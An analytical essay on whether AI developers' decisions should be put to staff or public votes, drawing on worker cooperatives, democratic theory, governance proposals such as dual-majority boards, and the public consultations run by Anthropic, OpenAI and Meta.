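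Many of these mills also employed people who were not members and had no vote. Non-members are the nearest thing to outsiders in the research on cooperatives, because members' decisions affect them but they can't vote. The difference mattered at Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, when one of its cooperatives, the appliance maker Fagor, collapsed in 2013 after the rest of the group declined to put in more money. Many of Fagor's Basque members moved to other Mondragon cooperatives, and some retired early. Employees of its subsidiaries in France and Poland, who were not members, had no claim to jobs at the other cooperatives.

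Voters at Fagor and the plywood mills looked after fellow voters well, but outsiders did not get the same protection, even when they worked for the same business. Neither case shows hostility to outsiders, and moving a Polish worker to a Basque factory would have been difficult in any case. AI developers have a similar group in the contractors who label data and check models for harmful output. These contractors often work for another company, and a ballot of employees would leave them out, although they may see problems in a model before most of the permanent staff do.

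Mondragon is also relevant to whether AI developers could slow down together. Its cooperatives share part of their profits and losses, so each gives up some independence. In December 2022, the members of two of its largest cooperatives, Orona and Ulma, voted by wide margins to leave. An agreement between AI developers would face the same risk if each company's staff could end it by a simple majority. Staff at the most successful company would be the most tempted to leave, because they would be giving up the most. A fixed term or a long notice period for withdrawal would give the other companies time to respond.

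### How AI staff differ from factory workers

Factory workers' main stake in their employers was their jobs. An experienced AI researcher who loses her job can probably find another quickly, so the fear of unemployment that Elson and his colleagues saw at Volkswagen would influence her much less. It would matter more for recruiters or support staff, whose skills are less scarce. For researchers, concern about the share price could easily replace that fear. Few of the workers in the German and Finnish studies had large holdings in their employer, so the results are a poor guide to how researchers would vote.

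The German works council study suggests that workers do most about harms that affect them at home. Many of the AI harms that worry the public would not affect AI developers' staff in the same way. An engineer in San Francisco, for example, is unlikely to lose her savings to voice-cloning fraud, and she may profit from software that replaces an office worker in another country. If the German pattern holds at AI developers, a staff vote would do little about either harm.

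An uncontrolled AI system or an engineered epidemic would also endanger her, so she has the same personal reason for caution as any other member of the public. Workers at a plant in Wolfsburg had no such reason when exhaust fumes harmed people in California. Whether this decides her vote depends on the size of the risk. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to reduce her own chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point, which is roughly how American government agencies value such reductions. If a delay would cost her $100,000 in shares, self-interest alone would lead her to support it only if it lowered her chance of dying by at least one percentage point. If she cared as much about each of three relatives in the same danger as about herself, a reduction of a quarter of a point for each of the four would be enough.

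That is still a large effect for one delay at one company. A release that added a tenth of a percentage point to everyone's risk of death would be a grave danger to the world, yet an employee who owned shares would vote for it if she considered only her own interests. Her concern for strangers would have to be strong enough to change her vote. The studies of worker directors, works councils and cooperatives are little help in judging how strong that concern would be, because none of them includes a case of workers voting to give up a large part of their own wealth to protect people they would never meet.

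## Giving people outside the company a vote

A staff vote gives only staff a say. If a developer's employees vote 3,000 to 2,000 to release a model, everyone else the model could harm has had no more say than if the chief executive had decided alone. In other industries, workers with votes mostly looked after each other and their neighbours. Several writers therefore want to give outsiders a vote, a veto or at least a hearing, and three AI companies have tried giving them a hearing.

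### Who should be in the electorate

The usual argument for including outsiders is the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who votes, so nobody can draw up the list of voters first. For example, if a company tests a model for biological dangers, outsiders may hardly notice, but if it does not, anyone alive could catch a resulting disease. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world voting on nearly everything. Because that is impractical, he also considered fallbacks, such as making decision-makers compensate the outsiders they harm.

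This problem is manageable for local decisions such as building a road, which mostly affects people who live nearby. A general-purpose AI model can affect people anywhere. The same release may help a student in Nairobi, put a translator in Lisbon out of work and slightly raise everyone's risk of a catastrophe.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person have power in proportion to her stake, which would limit the electorate's influence without excluding anyone. This would not justify a staff vote. Even if each of 5,000 employees had a thousand times as much at stake as the average person, they would together have 5 million votes against about 8 billion, or less than 0.1 per cent.

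Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, gave the best-known argument for a workers' electorate in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that a company, like a town, makes decisions its members must obey, and that people who must obey decisions have a right to take part in making them if they are competent to judge their own interests. If this reasoning justifies democracy in a state, it also justifies democracy in a company. Some object that employees can quit. Dahl replied that people can also leave a town, and nobody thinks this justifies running the town as a dictatorship.

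Dahl's argument concerns people who take orders, so it supports staff votes on how a company treats its staff, but it gives staff no special authority over outsiders. A democratic town can still pollute the river for the town downstream. Dahl's argument also applies unevenly within an AI developer, because a star researcher can leave more easily than a support worker but would have far more influence in practice.

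Philipp Stehr, in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* (2022), argued that supporters of workplace democracy have no good reason to give votes only to workers, because their reasons for including employees also apply to other groups the company governs or affects. At an AI developer, these might include contractors who label data, businesses that depend on its models, and people who live beside its data centres. Different groups could vote on different decisions, with staff voting on working hours and a much wider group on how much risk a release may carry.

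### The case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks bringing more people into more decisions about AI is a mistake. He made five objections in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, quotes three of them in its criticism of consultations by AI companies.

He first denies that most decisions about AI need democratic approval. A state has to justify its power because it forces people to obey, and a company that sells software usually doesn't force anyone. This argument is convincing for a chatbot's tone, since a user who dislikes it can switch to another chatbot, but much less convincing for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that the case for a public decision is stronger when the harms fall on third parties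 who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release.

Himmelreich's second objection is that public participation duplicates the work of legislatures and regulators. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster than governments, and that AI's effects cross borders. But a regulator can bind every rival at once, which no company's voters can do. That may matter more than speed when a precaution is costly, such as a long delay.

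He also objects that participation takes time and money, which tends to favour people with plenty of both. Choosing a few hundred people by lottery and paying them avoids much of this problem. It is harder to answer his fourth objection, that participants may overlook serious moral problems, particularly those of people who are absent or few in number. A representative sample of Americans, for example, leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born.

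Himmelreich argues for making the officials who govern AI more accountable to the public. He thinks wider participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. The two remedies are compatible, but if money and political attention are limited, a regulator with the power to stop a release would probably bring policy closer to public preferences than a citizens' panel at one company.

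### Who would vote, on what and with what force

The proposals for changing a company's structure range from a second chamber for workers to a public majority on the board. Ferreras and the Collective Intelligence Project offer designs that a company could adopt itself. The other two proposals would need legislation or a large transfer of shares. *How to Make AI Serve the Public* is by One Project, a non-profit that campaigns for economic democracy. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* is a plan that Abdul El-Sayed published in June 2026 while running for the US Senate in Michigan.

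| Proposal | Who votes | On what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-majority board (Ferreras) | Representatives of workers and of investors, in separate chambers | Main strategic decisions and the choice of top management | Both chambers must agree |
| Stakeholder council (Collective Intelligence Project) | A rotating group of experts and members of the public | The company's most contentious questions | Binding or advisory; the council might hold a board seat |
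| Evaluation jury (Collective Intelligence Project) | Experts in the relevant field | How serious a particular test result is | A severity score for management |
| Golden share (Collective Intelligence Project) | An outside body committed to the company's values | Specified violations of its mission | A veto |
| Public ownership (One Project) | The public, through citizens' assemblies and similar bodies | The company's direction and priorities | A governing share of the votes |
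| Public directors (Abdul for Senate) | Directors whom the public elects or public bodies appoint | Everything the board decides | Half the seats plus one |

Ferreras compares a company governed only by shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons. Unlike German codetermination, her design gives shareholders no casting vote. She expects workers to bring society's ethical concerns into the design of AI, but outsiders would have no seats. Her design therefore depends on staff preferences as much as an ordinary staff vote does.

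The Collective Intelligence Project's council would include outsiders, but its power would depend on details that the proposal leaves open. One seat on a board of eleven would give the public information and a voice, but it would decide a vote only when the other ten members split evenly. The golden share is stronger but narrower, because it can stop only the violations listed in its founding document. The Project also suggests placing a company under a perpetual purpose trust, as the clothing maker Patagonia did, but warns that established shareholders may resist and that raising money is harder for such trusts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weaker version of this idea.

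Public ownership would change both who votes and what the public stands to gain from speed. El-Sayed's plan supports a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that, according to the campaign, would transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to the public. The plan also adds an annual dividend for every American. Suppose a delay cost such a company $10 billion. The public's half of the loss would be $5 billion, or about $15 for each of 340 million Americans, compared with $100,000 for an employee who owned 0.001 per cent of the company. Losing $15 would hardly affect most people's view of a dangerous release, but a government that relied on the dividend to pay for popular programmes would have the full $5 billion at stake.

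Owning half of a company may also bring much less than half of the votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders' single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so a public body with half of the ordinary voting shares would have about 25 per cent. One Project recognises this problem and asks for a governing stake that is independent of whichever party is in office.

If public directors hold only a bare majority on the board, most of that majority's power goes to its least cautious member. Suppose a board has five shareholder directors who all want caution of 10 out of 100, and six public directors who want 30, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The median director of the eleven wants 30, although the median of the public group is 65. If the public also wants 65 and policy moves from 10 to 30, the gap shrinks from 55 to 35, which is a large improvement but far from public control.

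The method of choosing these directors matters just as much. A president who opposed any slowdown could appoint directors who agreed with him, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules. Elections would avoid that, but turnout might be low, and the companies would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on the campaign.

### What a double veto protects

A dual-majority board makes existing policy hard to change. Suppose investors want a caution level of 20, workers want 45 and the public wants 70. If the current level is 30, investors block any increase and workers block any decrease, so it stays at 30. A staff vote alone would have raised it to 45, which is closer to what the public wants.

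The two chambers can agree to change a policy that lies outside the range between their preferred levels of caution. Both would accept a rise from 10, for example, or a cut from 60, because even the workers want less caution than 60. The table shows where policy could end up under four arrangements, assuming that the chambers bargain until no further change would suit everyone whose consent they need. The third chamber, where there is one, represents the public.

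| Present policy | Staff vote alone | Dual-majority board | Three chambers, each with a veto | Any two of three chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | 45 |
| 30 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 45 | 30 to 45 | 60 | 45 |

Adding a public chamber with a veto prevents the cut from 60 but doesn't raise a policy of 30. Letting any two of the three chambers decide does raise it, but also lets investors and workers together cut a policy of 60. So a public veto suits a company that is already careful, and the two-of-three rule suits one that isn't.

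A double veto can also keep policy stricter than the public wants. If the public wanted 25 and policy were at 40, investors would agree to lower it, but workers, who want 45, would refuse.

The effect of a dual-majority board depends largely on what happens when its chambers disagree. Suppose investors want to test a new model for 4 weeks, workers for 10 and the public for 8. If every release needs both chambers' consent, workers can delay the model until week 10, 2 weeks longer than the public wants. If the company releases on management's schedule unless both chambers agree to extend testing, investors can block any testing beyond 4 weeks. A company that wanted the board to protect the public would therefore have to list releases among the strategic decisions that need both chambers' consent. It would also need a rule for who runs the company while the chambers can't agree on a chief executive.

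### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have so far preferred to consult outsiders without giving them a vote. Anthropic trained its early Claude models with a constitution, written principles that an AI system uses to judge and improve its own answers. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write another one. The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from Anthropic and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies.

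In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

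The organisers did not choose the winners by simple majority. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the organisers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The organisers chose that cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. Two statements that most participants supported scored below it. Fifty-six per cent agreed that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and 25 per cent disagreed. Fifty-eight per cent wanted AI to address historical injustices, and 27 per cent were against.

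*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants in this process would also govern those who disagreed. The scoring rule partly addresses that objection, because a large majority can't impose a principle that the other group rejects. But if only one group supports a protection for a minority, the rule can leave it out even when most people support it.

Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. To see whether these differences mattered, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless.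 On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The team had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles, and the lower bias doesn't prove that it did.

Anthropic never released that model. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one clause from the public's constitution, on disability rights, to train a model it did release.

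The exercise was also a poor guide to safety policy. The organisers asked participants how a chatbot should behave, and removed proposals such as having the AI report illegal activity because a constitution could not put them into effect. The Odyssean Institute points to vague entries such as "AI should be more convenient" as signs that participants knew too little about the task. With more information and more time to talk, they might have written fewer such entries.

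### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's first exercise dealt more directly with safety. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to write and rank endings to a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of in making AI safe. Two of the most popular endings were that people should fully understand the systems they rely on and that there should be enough regulation. Worry about too much regulation ranked last. Democracy Technologies reports that OpenAI promised to explore public input further but gave no specific steps.

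That year OpenAI also offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, on questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, published in Programmable Mutter, that the company wanted help with awkward questions that did not threaten its profits, and that it would not be bound by the answers. He thinks ordinary people gain more from organised groups with power of their own. His example is the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which struck for months in 2023 and won limits on how film studios could use AI copies of its members. Unions also help members work out what they want, which survey designers assume people already know. But like any electorate of insiders, the union bargained for its members, and its deal did nothing for people whom AI harms in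 other ways.

The largest change to written rules came from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all able to read English. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings.

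Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random ranking would produce 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have favoured what people like over what the document says. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

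On at least two of these subjects, participants wanted looser rules than the company did. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, many wanted political content tailored to particular readers, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of mass political manipulation and postponed the second until it had better safeguards. However, it clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician.

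So the public doesn't always favor caution, even though large majorities want testing and regulation. A binding vote by these participants would have loosened OpenAI's rules on permitted uses and brought them closer to what the participants wanted. It is doubtful that this would have served the public interest, because participants judged individual answers without considering what would happen if millions of people received tailored propaganda. OpenAI did not explain that risk to them and then ask again.

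OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy. Those include the limits that no customer or user can override, so public input had the least influence on the rules most important to safety.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forum on generative AI gave participants the most time to think. Meta held it on 28 and 29 October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The lab recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups online and asked experts questions. They answered the same survey before and after, which showed how discussion changed their minds.

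Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. They became somewhat more positive about AI during the weekend, so ordinary polls may overstate how much caution people would want if they learned more. However, Meta commissioned the event and chose the subject, and the questions were about chatbots rather than dangerous abilities or release dates.

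Meta does not appear to have published a comparison between the answers and its existing rules, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart they were. It also has not identified any rule it changed because of the forum. Ovadya and colleagues conclude that the forums only inform Meta's policies and products.

### How much power these exercises transferred

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power a company has handed over, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The examples in the last column are theirs.

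| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | |
| L1 | The company, after hearing recommendations on a question it chose | Meta's Community Forums; arguably Anthropic's public constitution |
| L2 | The public process writes a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | |
| L3 | The public process, with no veto if its decision is feasible and within its remit | |
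| L4 | As L3, and set conditions trigger the process automatically | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | |

OpenAI's work in 2025 counts as L1 because internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. The Facebook votes would have counted as L3 if turnout had reached 30 per cent, but it did not, so they count as L1.

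A high level does not guarantee that decisions reflect public preferences. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether particular posts should stay up, but its members are appointed experts, and Meta did not design it to be representative. A binding staff vote could likewise reach L3 or L4 in power while representing only employees. Ovadya and colleagues therefore rate the quality of a process separately, including whether its participants are representative and informed, and warn against making a poor process binding.

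By mid-2026 companies had not gone far beyond these experiments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found that efforts to democratise AI alignment (training models to behave as people want) did not seem "to have been meaningfully adopted".

### What consultation can do without a binding vote

A company that consults a representative sample at least knows which way to move its policy to bring it closer to what the public wants. Suppose its policy is at 30 on a scale where the sample wants 70. If the company moves a quarter of the way, to 40, the gap falls from 40 points to 30. A partial concession to an accurate sample can't move policy away from the public, as a staff vote can when staff want something different. Even a company that adopts only the suggestions that are easiest to adopt gets closer on every issue it changes.

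Consultation also lets a company correct participants' mistakes. Participants may ask for something impossible, or miss a danger that only appears at scale, and a company bound by their answer would have to carry it out. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content may have been good judgement. The public constitution reduced bias even though Anthropic had not committed to adopting it, but only in a model that the company kept as an experiment.

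A company can ignore the answers that would hurt its business most. Suppose the public asks for four small changes and a three-month delay. A company that makes only the four small changes can truthfully announce that it adopted 80 per cent of the public's proposals. If the announcement persuades legislators that they don't need to act, the company may end up less cautious than if nobody had asked the public.

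Moving from L1 to L2 would remove much of this freedom at little risk. Before consulting anyone, a company would publish the grounds on which it could reject an answer, such as illegality or a specific danger to users, and promise to adopt all other answers. It could then show a paid, representative panel the same test results that staff see, as far as security allows, and ask how much risk a release may carry. It could also publish its reasons for any rejection.

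One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set rules for AI. "Helping" could mean anything from L1 upwards, so the poll does not show whether respondents would want a panel's decision to bind a company.
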